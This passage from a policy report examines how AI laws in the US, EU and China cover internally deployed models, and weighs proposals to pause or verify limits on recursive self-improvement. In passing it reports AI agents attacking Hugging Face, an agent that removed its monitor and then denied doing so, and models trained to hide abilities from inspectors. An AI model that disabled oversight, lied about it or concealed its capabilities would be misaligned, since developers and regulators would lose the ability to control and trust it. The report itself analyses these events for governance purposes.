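The state laws also require companies to report "critical safety incidents", including those from internal use. Under California's law, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but it would not qualify on that ground unless it killed or injured someone.

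A model's deception can qualify even if no one is injured. The model must have deceived its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agent that removed its monitor in October and then denied doing so seems to meet the first two conditions. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it meets the third.

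New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. OpenAI took several days to notice the Hugging Face attack, so even a strict deadline would not have produced an early warning.

The public will learn less than the states do, because reports on incidents and internal risk are exempt from public-records requests. California must publish a yearly report from January 2027, but it will include only anonymised and combined information about incidents.

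### Whether the EU's rules apply

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. A system comes under the act when a company puts it "into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. The duties most relevant to automated research apply to models and begin when a company places a model "on the market", so they don't seem to cover a model used only inside the company.

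Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that it usually would not. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, calls the question open but finds this argument the most persuasive:

1. A model needs tools, permissions and access to computers before it can do much research. Once a company adds these, it has built an AI system.
2. When the company makes that system available to its staff in the EU, it has put the system into service.
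3. Recital 97 of the act provides that if a company builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.

The rules for models would then apply even if no customer had used the model. Guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, offer some support for this reading because they list internal use as an example of placing a model on the market.

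The best contrary argument comes from the same recital, under which the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its research qualifies, since customers buy the finished model and not the experiments behind it. A regulator could reply that building the successor is essential to selling it. The regulator seems to have the better argument when the successor is meant for sale. However, a recital only guides interpretation, and the act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market.

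Another exemption covers systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this includes, for example, a model made to study how deception arises, but not one that speeds up development of a commercial product. A company in California could also try to avoid the act by keeping its research agents away from staff in Europe, but the act may still apply if the company sends the agents' results to a team in Paris.

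### What the EU code would require

If the act applies, the code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how a company can comply. The code is voluntary, but its signatories accept duties that no American state imposes. They must assess risk throughout a model's life. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission counts that life from the start of the large pre-training run. The code names the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories may continue to develop or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

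This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a company to stop, but each signatory defines its own levels of acceptable risk, much as companies set their own thresholds in their safety frameworks.

The code also requires a detailed Model Report, which must describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or test other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with other AI systems. A regulator watching for recursive self-improvement would want this information, but the report isn't due until the company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for purely internal systems, regulators would mainly receive the company's general safety framework, along with reports of serious incidents. If Pistillo is right that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, the detailed report could be due much earlier.

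For a model that the company eventually releases, the problem is mostly timing. The duty to assess risk covers the months of internal use, but the authorities may not see the full report until the model has already helped build the next one.

### Gaps that remain when the rules apply

Even with clearer definitions, gradual changes to a system could go undisclosed. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February, with more training and new tools. By March it may be far more capable, yet no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure. California and New York let the company decide which changes are substantial. The EU code requires an update when a company has reasonable grounds to believe its earlier case for safety no longer holds, but the company makes that judgement too.

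Internal models can differ from public ones in their safeguards and permissions as well as their abilities. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them edit code or start training runs. Tests of the public version are therefore weak evidence about the internal one.

Regulators also have little independent information. Customers, researchers and journalists can examine a public model, but only the company knows which models it uses in-house. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test data. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies a reason to be accurate, but a state cannot punish a false statement until someone discovers it.

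Employees could discover one, and California and Illinois protect some employees who report dangers. These special protections cover staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents. A capabilities researcher who sees how much agents do without supervision may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. New York's act contains no special whistleblower protection.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads California's law more favourably. It stresses that the law covers internal deployment, including the risk that models evade oversight, and requires companies to explain, before extensive internal use, why their safeguards are adequate. American law therefore does address unreleased models. This is compatible with Kwon and Casper's criticism, because a law can cover internal use and still leave the company to decide what counts as extensive, what to measure and what is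 adequate.

One remedy would be to base legal duties on what a system does. A model that writes training code for its successor would then be covered whether the company called this research or deployment. Kwon and Casper note that regulators would struggle to verify such descriptions. A limit on the total computing used to run an unreleased model would be easier to check, but it could catch harmless uses and miss a few dangerous ones.

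### The American executive order

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing frontier models (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that developers would give the government access 30 days before a planned public release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days.

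The order does not cover internal deployment. The timetable counts back from a model's release date. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, so the government would have gained access after five months. A model that a company never plans to release has no such date, so Anthropic's Model 2 could have helped with research indefinitely without coming under the framework.

The framework also selects models by their hacking skills, which agencies measure with a classified test, as IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* explains. A model could be excellent at AI research and still fall below the test's threshold. The government could not use the order to demand a delay even for a model above the threshold. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the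 order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance approval to develop a model.

### China's plans

China's planned AI legislation is not yet law, so it imposes no duty on a company that uses an unreleased model to build another. The country's 2023 interim measures on generative AI exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, which leaves the same gap as other rules tied to release. The five-level scheme described earlier, with licences for systems that do most of the research, would cover internal use, but it is a commentator's proposal, not a government draft.

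## Proposals for agreed limits and pauses

If only one company stops automated AI research, it may just hand the lead to a rival. In 2026, governments, campaigners and employees of AI companies therefore began to discuss limits that several companies or countries would accept together. Some proposals would restrict only recursive self-improvement, while others would slow or halt all frontier AI work. Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Most of the proposals leave at least one of these unspecified.

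### Calls from governments

On 21 September, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore signed it, but nobody from the American or Chinese government did. The signatories called for compulsory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access to assess risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

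The statement contains no threshold and does not mention recursive self-improvement. Convening states is also a much weaker measure than stopping a project, since the states could meet and agree on nothing. If "deployment" means release to outsiders, as it does in the American state laws, a company could still use an untested model to build the next one.

Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, made somewhat firmer commitments on 9 November. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they will follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise "across the model lifecycle", a phrase that could cover the months before a release. They also agreed to build a common framework for evaluating risks such as loss of control. They did not agree to limit any research. The French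 version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the matters that need immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks, Al Jazeera reported. None of these appeals sets a limit, though they could lead to the institutions that a limit would need.

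### Limits on recursive self-improvement

AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which three civil society organisations issued on 24 September, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The signatories object that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and want governments to use those limits to establish one common, independently verified threshold. An independent authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems, including those used internally, meet safety requirements. Auditors would decide what to test, and governments would prepare ways to shut systems down in a crisis.

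Four days later, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), published *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. He asked countries to press companies for an immediate limit that would last until researchers had made the process safe, and noted that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged the same. Brakel also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China, and opposed any law that would shield AI companies from liability.

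Neither statement specifies how much automation it would prohibit. A ban on full recursive self-improvement would stop nothing today, because people still set research priorities and decide which models to train. Most work at the frontier developers would stop if the ban covered any use of AI to improve AI. A useful threshold would have to fall between the two, where staff and AI systems share the work and a limit is hardest to define.

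### Limits on pace and compute

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that 1,386 employees of frontier developers have signed since July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter does not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also said that the industry may have to pace development to give society time to adapt. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

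Anthropic expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a prediction, not a promise, and the condition depends on a verification system that does not exist. The company argues that a pause by one developer alone would change who leads without producing the wider deliberation that is missing.

Critics consider this an excuse. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), chief executive Anthony Aguirre says Anthropic should stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and push for binding laws that make its competitors stop too. Such laws would only partly meet Anthropic's condition, because they would bind its American rivals but not its Chinese ones.

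The most detailed plans for American rules come from the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, give the government four options:

- a temporary pause on improving any model, including internal ones, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers
- minimum shares of compute, perhaps 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes
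- a limit on which models may do AI research, such as only those that finished training at least nine months earlier
- a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, as estimated by independent assessors

The minimum shares would leave 5% of compute for everything else. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models international agreements, assumes that a developer at full speed spends half its compute on capabilities research and that progress varies with the square root of that compute. Under these assumptions, cutting the share to 5%, a tenth of its usual level, would slow progress to about a third of its normal speed.

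The nine-month rule would delay the use of each new model about 20 times as long as Anthropic's 14-day wait does. The risk ceiling of 1% per month would allow a risk of about 11% over a year, so it is less strict than it sounds. Lifland and colleagues think a risk ceiling would be the best option if the government carried it out well, because companies could move faster whenever they had strong evidence of safety. But the risk estimates would be subjective, whereas auditors can measure compute and check when a model finished training.

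### Pausing frontier development as a whole

The AI Futures Project also has an international proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). It describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, from 2030 to 2040, and is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI systems match top human experts, and resume in 2040.

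The AI Futures Project would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Publication would remove much of the reason to race, because no company could keep a discovery to itself, but it would also give every discovery to anyone running a secret project. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo allows that the pause could continue indefinitely past 2040 if alignment remained unsolved, according to an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

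*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. More than 60 organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre.

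| Proposal | What it would restrict | What triggers it | What lifts it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Connect | Recursive self-improvement | A common threshold that governments have yet to set | Evidence that it is safe, with no test specified | Governments, with an independent authority |
| Brakel | Use of recursive self-improvement | Nothing further; it would start at once | Research that makes it safe | Companies, under pressure from governments |
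| *Pacing the Frontier* | Pace of automated AI development | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Frontier development | Other leading developers verifiably slow down or stop | Not specified | Not specified |
| Lifland and colleagues | All capability gains, research compute, the models that do research, or total risk | A government order | The government loosens the limit as it measures capabilities or risk | US government, with outside auditors |
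| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Frontier development as a whole | AI systems match top human experts, in 2035 in the scenario | Enough progress on alignment, in 2040 in the scenario | The US and China at first, each regulating its own companies |

Agreeing on when to lift a limit may be especially hard. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group in October that tried to list the conditions for going ahead. Suggestions ranged from fixing computer security weaknesses to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they imagined different outcomes. Better computer security would help against a system that is mainly very good at hacking, but much less against one whose reasoning people cannot follow at all.

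### Verification

Limits on compute are the easiest to verify, because frontier AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors would have to answer four questions.

| Question | Evidence | A way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company use its declared chips as it says? | Records of its models and their outputs | Falsify the records |
| Did that use follow the rules? | Tests of the models | Train a model to hide an ability |
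| Did the declared data centres do any other large-scale work? | An account of all the computing their chips performed | Report working chips as idle or broken |
| Are there undeclared data centres? | Chip sales, electricity use and satellite images | Spread smuggled chips over many small sites |

Security features inside AI chips, separate monitoring devices and protected whistleblowers could each provide evidence of whether a country is keeping to agreed limits. A country that wanted to cheat would have to evade several of them at once. Much of this technology still needs development and testing.

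The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips through sales records and by finding the largest data centres. They would move these chips to licensed sites that the other side could inspect. The technology to monitor the sites would take one to two years to prepare. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, the untraced 1.5% would still be 300,000 chips, although a secret project would have to gather and power them without being noticed.

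Anthropic is more pessimistic, warning that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. The two assessments are compatible, because outsiders can easily see a large data centre but would find it hard to tell what it is running.

Automated research is harder to detect than a large training run because an agent uses chips in much the same way whether it writes software for a customer or training code for its own developer. An agreement that allowed companies to run models but not train them could therefore leave thousands of automated researchers free to look for better algorithms. To prevent this, inspectors would need to know who was using the agents and for what. Companies and governments would be reluctant to reveal this.

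Even a well-verified pause may weaken with time. Gan models two countries that have both paused, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly restarts, the leader has to find out and respond before the follower catches up. At the start of the pause, catching up would take the follower 12 months. But in the model, both countries keep installing chips, and compute doubles every six months. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months.

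When the countries have less time to respond, they need closer monitoring to deter cheating, and at some point the monitoring costs more than they gain from the agreement. The table shows how long cooperation can last in Gan's example.

| Terms of the pause | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| Basic agreement | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
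| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, far longer than any of these. Gan's exact dates are unreliable because they depend on assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario. The mechanism is more credible, and it suggests that a pause would last longer if it also limited new chips. Gan also cites Baker (2023), who drew on nuclear verification and stressed quick detection and rules that change with the technology.

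### When restraint is rational

Conitzer shows that whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as news coverage often calls it, depends on the size of the danger and on whether a second project adds to it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead, although both would be better off if neither did. In Conitzer's game, two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that goes ahead gains 1, and each project causes expected harm of r to both players. The table gives one player's result.

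| | Harms add up, r = 1/4 | Harms add up, r = 3/4 | Harms add up, r = 3/2 | Second project adds no harm, r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go ahead | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Only this player goes ahead | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only the rival goes ahead | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Neither goes ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice | Go ahead | Go ahead | Refrain | Do what the rival does |

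If the harms from the two players add up, going ahead changes a player's result by 1 − r whatever the rival does, so each player gains by going ahead when r is below 1. If both go ahead, each ends up with 1 − 2r, which is a loss when r is above 1/2. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. In that range, each player gains by breaking a promise to refrain, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties. If r is above 1, each player does better to refrain even if the rival goes ahead.

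In the last column, the danger is all or nothing. Either any such project would be catastrophic or none would, so a second one adds no danger. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles, the other might as well do so too, yet both would be safer with none. Neither player wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, so inspections mainly provide reassurance.

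The payoffs also show how much reassurance a player needs. If the rival goes ahead with probability p, refraining costs r × p on average and going ahead costs r − 1. Refraining is therefore better when

p < (r − 1) / r

The players need less trust in each other when the danger is greater. With r = 3/2, a player should refrain only if the chance that the rival will go ahead is below one in three. With r = 10, a player should refrain even if that chance is as high as 89%.

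These results assume that both players agree on the danger. If one thinks r is 1/4 and the other thinks it is 3/2, the optimist will go ahead. The pessimist should then go ahead too if a second project adds no harm, so a single optimist can start a race that the other player considers disastrous. Shared evidence about the risk could therefore matter as much as inspections. The game also treats recursive self-improvement as a single decision, which Conitzer calls a convenient abstraction. Governments could make it a single decision in practice by defining a clear red line.

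*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their development speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The companies care only about profits, which a disaster would end. When the danger is low, they race. At intermediate levels, they may race or show restraint, and when the danger is high enough, restraint is stable but racing throughout is not. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. Secrecy about internal models makes it harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

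### Deterrence

Threats might restrain countries that cannot agree on limits. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Fudenberg and Koh describe such threats as a possible way to sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

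In Conitzer's game, with r = 3/4 and harms that add up, going ahead is worth 1/4 more than refraining. Suppose rivals would destroy half of all projects before they caused any benefit or harm, and each owner would lose 1/2 if its project were destroyed. Going ahead would then bring an average gain of 1/8 from surviving projects and an average loss of 1/4 from destroyed ones, so refraining would be better.

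The main objection is that a state would find it hard to tell when its rival has crossed the line, because progress inside a company is hard to see from outside. The state might attack over a false alarm or wait until the rival's AI systems could defend themselves. Faster automated research would leave less time to check. An attack could also start a war, and destroying a data centre does not destroy algorithms the rival has copied elsewhere.

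Plan A includes a version of this threat that the two countries would agree to. Each could hold switches that disable the other's new chips, or they could build data centres in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that the plan has no adequate procedure for settling disputes before one country uses its switch, and asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Inspections would reduce false alarms, but the two governments could still disagree about what an inspector's finding meant.

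### The case against limits

A strong objection to a pause by one country is that less careful rivals may catch up, and Gan's model partly supports it. In the model, if a foreign rival keeps racing, a domestic risk ceiling or a rule about older AI models lowers the danger from the country's own AI systems but raises the danger worldwide. Both rules cause most of their delay late in development, when catching up gives the rival very capable systems. Minimum shares of compute spread the delay more evenly.

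Lifland and colleagues reply that American limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not a lead of a few months in research. On this view, the United States can slow its research without losing its real advantage, while it continues to deploy AI. Parrack's argument is strongest if scarce compute limits research. If better algorithms can largely make up for fewer chips, a few months' lead in research is worth more and the United States risks more by slowing down.

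Limits would also delay benefits, including treatments for people who are ill now. How much is lost depends on what a limit restricts. A rule that reserved 70% of compute for customers would leave existing models in use and might make them cheaper, whereas a long halt to frontier development would postpone discoveries that better models could make possible. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the abundance. Critics who think superintelligence is unlikely to destroy humanity believe that limits would certainly delay benefits, but doubt that they would make people safer.

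Governments could abuse the power to decide who may build AI. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) cautions against using Anthropic's warning as a pretext to entrench American companies or escalate rivalry with Beijing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that its draft treaty would create some risk of authoritarianism, but thinks the present course creates more. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* counters that Plan A's rules for factories, large buyers and data centres amount to registration and inspection, similar to how governments have long regulated food.

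The comparison with food inspection is fair for counting chips but less convincing for rules about research, since a food inspector does not decide which ideas a company may pursue. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a risk ceiling is less robust to a malicious or incompetent government. Fixed compute shares leave officials less discretion, and Plan A's public research would make it harder for a few companies to keep an advantage.

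The restricted activity is also hard to define, because AI systems already take part in most AI research. A government can avoid that problem by restricting something auditors can measure, such as research compute or the age of the models that do research, but these rules are imprecise. In a comment on the employees' letter, Shengjia Zhao supports international measures but warns that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

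Answering these objections does not make an agreement likely. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that important groups may not take pacing seriously until the American or Chinese government treats it as a priority, or at least a possibility. It thinks an agreement would require mutual self-interest rather than trust. In Conitzer's terms, both governments would first have to believe that the danger is large enough to make restraint worthwhile.
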